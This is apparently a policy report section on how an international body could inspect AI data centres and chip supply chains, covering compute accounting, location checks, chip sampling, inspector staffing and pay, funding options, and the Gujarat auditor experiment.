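For an inspector, AI chips have some advantages over nuclear material. They come in separate pieces, and newer ones can identify themselves. Belfield also notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers.

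The hardest problem is that the same chips can do permitted work one day and prohibited work the next. If a reactor operator removes plutonium, inspectors can still find the shortage months later. A prohibited training run leaves no such shortage because every chip is still in its rack, and the operator can delete the records and copy the finished model to another country.

Inspectors could respond with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator would record every job its chips ran, and inspectors would verify the records. The operator and inspectors would then check whether the chip-hours not accounted for were enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has about 72 million chip-hours a month. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 of them, or just under 1%.

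The accounts would therefore have to be accurate to within about 1% each month, and small errors in measuring how busy the chips were could hide an entire run. Plants that process plutonium have the same problem, since a 1% uncertainty can conceal enough plutonium for a bomb. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the problem nearly disappears, because one run would use almost 80% of the site's capacity for a year.

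Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may also be able to spread one large run across several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors who checked each centre separately might find nothing unusual. To detect the run, they would have to combine records from every centre, including those in different countries.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. This makes an inspection body's workload harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors would deal with only a few large owners. But the owner of a data centre may not know what its customers are running, and a customer can move to another provider before the next visit.

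The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about 25% between 2015 and 2025. At 3.3-fold growth a year, AI computing capacity increases by that much in just under ten weeks. The number of sites grows more slowly because each new one tends to be larger, but larger sites need more checks. If a site grew from 100,000 chips to 330,000, inspectors would have to test about 760 chips instead of 230 to have the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips. A body that plans its staff two years ahead, as the IAEA does, could face 11 times as much computing capacity by the end of that period.

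### What hardware could take over

Monitoring equipment is more important for AI than for nuclear material because software changes faster than inspectors can visit. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. The table combines the assessments of Avellar and Grunewald with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Work it could replace | Readiness | What still needs a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks over the internet | Trips to confirm where chips are | Basic prototype; Nvidia is developing its own version | Chips that are switched off or in storage |
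| Remote video | Some inventory visits | Existing technology, but open to faked images | Installing cameras and checking for tampering |
| Random chip returns | Testing chips on site | New, but uses ordinary shipping | Chips that arrive late or not at all |
| Security features in chips | Checking which programs ran | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain | Replacing or isolating insecure chips |
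| Devices that intercept data between chips | Checking whether jobs match their descriptions | Needs new analysis methods and possibly new hardware | Installing the devices and looking for cables that bypass them |
| Power and other sensors | Checking how busy the chips were | Unsolved technical problems | Calibration and inspection of seals |

Location checks are probably the closest to large-scale use. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't normally be more than 1,000 km away. The chip signs its reply with its own key, which makes it hard for another chip to answer in its place. Operators can delay replies to disguise a chip's location or use faster connections to make it seem closer, so the body would need many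 servers near places where smuggling is likely.

Random returns would require an owner to ship a chosen chip to an inspection office within a day or two. This would disturb a data centre less than it may seem. Operators already replaced about 0.45% of chips each year because of faults in one group of 1,056 that Avellar and Grunewald describe. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 90% chance of discovering that 1,000 were missing would require returning 230 chips, or 0.23% of the total.

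Both methods show where chips are but not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods in their catalogue need years of research. They add that a secure processor that monitors an AI chip could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. They suggest giving inspectors more physical access until such equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

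One promising method would let inspectors replace some software checks with physical ones. Operators could connect chips in groups of 128 and limit the data passing between groups, so that the connections between them were fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for training one large model together. An isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a site with 100,000 could take seven hours. Inspectors would then have time to find a violation on a quarterly visit, provided the limits stayed in place and nobody had added hidden cables.

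Installing equipment would be a large job. A site with 100,000 chips in servers of eight has 12,500 servers. If fitting and checking a device took half an hour per server, one site would take about 780 working days and 100 sites would take 78,000. The operators' technicians could fit the devices, but inspectors would have to watch them or check their work afterwards. Installing devices at the factory would avoid this work for new chips.

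After that, the number of inspectors would depend heavily on the false alarm rate. Suppose the 100 sites have ten million chips in total, inspectors visit each site four times a year, and every alarm takes two people one day to investigate. If one chip in 100,000 raised a false alarm each month, there would be 100 alarms a month. Visits and alarms together would take 7,200 inspector-days a year, or 72 inspectors, not counting travel. At one chip in 10,000, the total would rise to 28,800 inspector-days and 288 inspectors, twice as many as monthly visits would require without the equipment.

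## Staffing and paying for an AI inspection body

Monthly visits to 100 data centres would take 288 inspectors, and keeping two people at each site around the clock would take 1,100. The cost depends largely on pay, because the body would have to hire some of its staff from an industry that pays several times as much as international organisations do.

### The yearly cost of three inspection plans

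*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A low estimate of the cost of employing an inspector is the €150,000 a year assumed earlier, which leaves room for pensions and allowances. A high estimate is €450,000, roughly the bottom of the engineers' range at $1.10 to the euro. Inspectors who travel also need about €70,000 a year for 100 days in the field. Multiplying these costs by 2.5, as for a nuclear inspectorate, covers analysts, equipment and management. A travelling inspector then costs €550,000 a year on the low estimate and €1.3 million on the high one, and an inspector who lives near the site costs €375,000 or €1.125 million.

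| Plan for 100 sites | Inspectors | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | 24 | €13 million | €31 million |
| Monthly visits | 288 | €158 million | €374 million |
| Two people present at all hours | 1,100 | €413 million | €1,238 million |

The low estimate is close to what existing bodies spend per inspector. The IAEA's verification budget is about €620,000 for each of its 275 core inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 inspectors at the OPCW, so its verification budget is €330,000 per inspector and its whole budget is €830,000 per inspector.

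At the low estimate, monthly visits would cost almost as much as all IAEA verification (€171.4 million) and nearly five times as much as OPCW verification (€33.2 million). A permanent presence would cost almost as much as the IAEA's entire regular budget. One visit a year would be cheap even at AI salaries, but inspectors would catch few prohibited training runs.

These sums cover only data centres. The 320 people needed to watch chip factories, interview researchers and review applications would add €120 million to €360 million, excluding travel. The estimate of 11 people per site for a permanent presence may also be too low. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet missile factory for 13 years. With 30 people per site, the plan would cost between €1.1 billion and €3.4 billion a year.

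*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reached a similar range by reviewing the budgets of 20 international organisations. It estimated that an organisation enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year (about €45 million to €455 million). The cost of monthly visits falls within that range at either rate of pay.

AI companies spend far more than this. Curl wrote in 2024 that large technology companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. If they spent $200 billion in a year, the most expensive plan in the table would cost less than 1% of that. The chips alone for a single site with 100,000 H100s would cost about €2.8 billion at 2025 prices, while monthly inspections of the site would cost €1.6 million to €3.7 million a year.

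### What governments have paid for so far

The budgets of national AI institutes show how much governments have been willing to pay. Curl puts the 2024 budget of the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at £100 million (about €120 million). The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had $10 million (about €9 million). Their combined budgets were less than the low estimate for the cost of monthly inspections.

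The comparison is rough because neither institute was set up to inspect data centres. The UK institute's work ranged from setting standards to awarding research grants, while the US institute concentrated on evaluating models. The gap between their budgets is more informative. The United States has most of the large sites and would probably have to pay the largest share of an inspection budget, yet it gave its institute less than a tenth of what Britain gave its own.

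The two institutes belong to an international network that also includes the EU AI Office. Belfield suggests that an international agency could grow out of this network. Such an agency would start with experienced staff, but they would mostly know how to test models rather than count chips or trace cables.

Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle to an enforcement body. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control much of the supply chain for AI chips and can already set rules through export controls, so they have little reason to give that power to an international organisation.

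### Hiring inspectors that AI companies also want

Most inspection work at a data centre doesn't require someone who can build a frontier model. Technicians can check serial numbers and test chips, and network engineers can look for hidden connections. The body would need machine-learning experts for harder questions, such as whether a program does what its operator claims. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers would submit all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques.

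Paying high salaries only to these experts would cost much less than paying them to every inspector. If 29 of the 288 inspectors earned €450,000 and the rest €150,000, salaries would come to €52 million a year. Paying everyone €450,000 would cost €130 million, and paying everyone €150,000 would cost €43 million. But member states might object to paying one inspector three times as much as a colleague on the same visit, and €450,000 is still well below what the best-paid engineers earn.

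Keeping inspectors could be as hard as hiring them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away expertise. With the same limit, an AI body of 288 inspectors would have to replace about 41 a year. If companies hired inspectors away after an average of three years, the body would have to replace 96 a year. With a six-month training course, about 48 people would be in training at any time, compared with 21 under the seven-year limit.

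AI inspectors would also need more retraining than chemical weapons inspectors. The OPCW's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Doubling each AI inspector's training from 15 to 30 days a year would reduce their field days from 100 to about 92. Monthly visits would then require 23 more inspectors and cost about €13 million more at the low estimate.

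People who know the industry well enough to inspect it often have ties to it. A former employee may still own shares in a company, and an inspector who hopes to work there next year has reason to be lenient. The body could make inspectors sell their shares, bar them from inspecting former employers and ban them from joining an inspected company for a year after they leave. Paying 41 departing inspectors their full salary during that year would cost about €6 million. An unpaid ban would save that money but discourage applicants.

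Clearing inspectors is harder for an international body than for a national one, because a security clearance shows that one government trusts a person. A US clearance would hardly reassure the Chinese government. Each host government would probably want to vet inspectors itself, which would give it the same power to reject them that Iran has used against the IAEA.

The body could reduce the need for vetting by limiting what inspectors can take away. Under the draft agreement, inspectors' access to code and data would be logged, and they could not remove data or storage devices from the site. Baker and colleagues propose using monitoring devices, examined by both sides, that could analyse data confidentially. Fewer people would then need to see a company's models, although the specialists who examined the devices would have to be highly trusted.

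### Borrowing inspectors from states and companies

Governments could lend inspectors to the body and continue to pay them. Lending all 288 would save the body €43 million in salaries, about 27% of the low cost estimate for monthly visits. But an inspector whose next promotion depends on a government may not want to report something that embarrasses that government.

States have often accepted this kind of bias because both sides' inspectors have it. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analyses 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements. In the multilateral ones, states inspected each other in 53%, a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%.

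The draft agreement combines the two approaches. It would create an international technical body and also require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Each country could rely on its own inspectors, and neither could approve a run alone, but either could delay a rival's legitimate work by refusing to sign.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new organisation with its own inspectors, because its findings would be harder to dismiss as political. It would rely first on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. This would reduce the need for inspectors but not for people who understand the data.

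Companies could also lend staff, who would have the most current knowledge but would see competitors' secrets during inspections. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would be hard to find a major site that wasn't run by either their own employer or a competitor. Using company staff to train inspectors and design tests would be safer than sending them on visits.

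### Who should pay

The next table compares possible funding sources. The concentration of AI computing in the United States and China is a problem for nearly all of them.

| Source of money | Predictability | Independence | Exposure to one large payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions based on national income | Amount known, payment date uncertain | Payers can't choose inspections but can press for a lower total | High: the US and China would pay about 44% on the IAEA's scale |
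| Contributions based on AI computing capacity | Each state's share could change quickly | The same | Very high: the US could owe over 70% |
| Levy on new chips | Low, because it follows sales | Good if collection is automatic | High, because there are few manufacturers |
| Yearly levy on chips in use | Better, because chips last for years | Good, though owners save money by hiding chips | High, because there are few large owners |
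| Fees from inspected companies | Good while their sites stay open | Poor if the company chooses the inspector | High, because there are few large owners |
| Voluntary contributions | Low | Poor, because donors can attach conditions or stop | Depends on the donors |

Curl argues that states should pay according to how much they benefit. The International Maritime Organization, for example, bases contributions on the size of each country's merchant fleet. An AI body could base them on computing capacity. If shares depended on who owns that capacity, the United States would owe at least €111 million of the €158 million for monthly visits. Curl would cap each member's contribution, which would limit the US share but shift part of the cost to countries with few AI chips.

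Under the draft agreement, members of the Executive Council would pay the whole regular budget. At first, the only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to the budget, so either could block it. If they shared the cost equally and one stopped paying, a body with a reserve of 10% of its annual budget would run out of money in early August.

This arrangement has an advantage over the IAEA's because each government would be paying for inspections of its main rival, and withholding money would put those inspections at risk. But a government that decided to break the agreement would gain from stopping all inspections at once. Another draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, has a conference of all the parties decide the budget, though this doesn't help if the largest payers refuse to pay.

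A very small levy on chips could fund inspections. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold to 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 28 million of those were added that year. A charge of €6 on each would raise €168 million, enough for monthly visits at the low estimate. The charge would be about 0.02% of the 2025 price of an H100.

A levy on new chips raises less when sales fall, but inspectors still have to check all the old chips. An agreement that slowed AI development would probably reduce sales, so the body could lose income because the agreement was working. A charge of €4 a year on every H100-equivalent in use would avoid this problem and raise about €160 million a year. Owners could save money by declaring fewer chips, but hiding 100,000 H100s would save only €400,000 a year, a weak reason to risk being caught.

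Companies could also pay directly for inspections. Curl estimates that audit fees of about $200,000 from each of some 45 leading AI companies would raise around $10 million a year. This would cover about 6% of the cost of monthly visits. To cover all of it, the owners of the 100 sites would have to pay about €1.6 million per site. They could easily afford that, so the inspectors' independence is a bigger concern than the price. A fixed fee that the company can't negotiate protects independence better than a fee it pays to an auditor of its choice.

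Voluntary contributions are the least suitable source for inspectors' salaries. Curl notes that they make up more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. He argues that an AI organisation should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. For other work, it could require a minimum number of donors for each project and cap each donor's share.

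Combining several funding sources doesn't solve the problem if they all depend on the same country. Suppose half the budget comes from states, with the US share of that half capped at 25%, and the other half comes from fees. If American companies pay 70% of the fees, and the US government withholds its share and forbids the companies to pay theirs, the body loses up to 47.5% of its income.

The body would need a larger budget if it also had to share the benefits of AI, as Belfield proposes. Curl estimates that sharing them could cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. That would give countries without large data centres a good reason to join, but inspection would have to compete with aid for money, as it does at the IAEA. If inspection received 39% of the budget, the same share as verification at the IAEA, monthly visits at the low estimate would require a total budget of about €406 million.

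### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat that tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants that had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and it ran alongside the experiment with extra inspections described earlier.

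Under the existing system, each plant hired its own auditor, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit would usually cost more, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could disqualify those who filed false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

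The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings had been. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

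Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new one, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these same firms reported more honestly under the new system's incentives.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports posed the greatest risk to these plants.

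Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose.

### Applying the result to AI audits

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company selects and pays the people who evaluate its models or audit its safety practices. The conflict remains even if the company has promised to admit outside evaluators or the law requires it to hire an auditor. The old rules in Gujarat show that certifying auditors, rotating them and threatening to disqualify them may not remove it.

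AI companies could instead pay fixed fees into a pool run by a regulator or an international body, which would assign the auditors. At Curl's price of $200,000 per audit, 45 companies would pay $9 million in total. Repeating a fifth of the audits would add $1.8 million, or $40,000 per company.

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. If only three organisations could evaluate a frontier model and one had ties to its developer, the regulator would have to choose between two. Companies would also object to giving their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen. A regulator could let them challenge an auditor over a stated conflict of interest, but not ask for a different one without such a reason.

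Repeat checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit. A second team can count the same chips or run the same safety test on a saved copy of the model. Judgements about whether a company manages risk responsibly are harder to check, because two honest auditors might disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second team on these judgements could discourage auditors from reporting unusual concerns.

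*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed scale with four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, auditors would inspect sites at short notice, destroy sample chips to examine them, and monitor continuously for deception. According to the proposal, this level is not yet feasible. Even an independent auditor might therefore miss a company that was actively hiding something.

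The drop in pollution in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that punished violators. If an AI auditor reports only to the company's board, better reports may change little, because the board can ignore them. The company has a much stronger reason to comply if the auditor reports to a regulator that can stop a training run.

### Protecting coverage after the first budget

Member states could agree to raise the budget automatically when costs rise. They would also need to make that agreement hard to set aside, because the IAEA's members set aside their agreed price adjustment two years in a row (G-77 and China, 2026). An AI treaty could require a vote to stop an increase rather than to approve it.

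The price index used to adjust the budget would also matter. If AI salaries rose by 10% a year and the budget by 2%, the budget would pay for 31% fewer people after five years. Linking the budget to AI salaries would prevent this, but it would commit governments to paying whatever the industry pays and put less pressure on the body to save money.

A reserve would protect inspections from late payment. If two states each paid half of the budget, the body would need a reserve of about €79 million to continue monthly visits for a year without one state's contribution. But finance ministries dislike leaving that much money unused, and a large reserve could make governments less worried about paying late.

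The body would also need spare money for unplanned visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because governments may hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful ally. But a faulty sensor could use up the travel budget by triggering needless inspections. A yearly limit on automatic inspections would control the cost, though an operator could use up that year's inspections by setting off false alarms.

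A budget tied to the number of sites would grow as sites were added, but not as existing sites got larger. At about €1.6 million per site, 20 more sites would add €32 million. But if a site grew from 100,000 chips to 330,000, each visit would take about 17 inspector-days instead of 12 to test enough chips for the same chance of finding 1,000 dummies. The old sum per site would pay for only about two thirds of that work. A budget tied to the number of chips would grow faster than the work, rising from €158 million to €1.7 billion in two years at the current growth rate.

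A better formula would base the budget on the inspector-days needed to meet an agreed detection probability. Governments might object that this lets the inspectorate set its own budget, since its staff would estimate how long each check takes. An outside review of those estimates every two years would partly address this concern.

Finally, the member states could publish a coverage target. The Indian delegation to the OPCW could press for 241 inspections because everyone knew it was the earlier number. But a target that counts only visits isn't enough. If inspectors tested 115 chips per visit instead of 230, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 dummy chips among 100,000 would fall from 90% to just under 70%, while the published coverage stayed at 100%. The target should therefore include the number of chips tested at each type of site. Governments may resist publishing that number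 because it would help an operator work out the chance of being caught, but if the chance is high enough, knowing it should discourage cheating.
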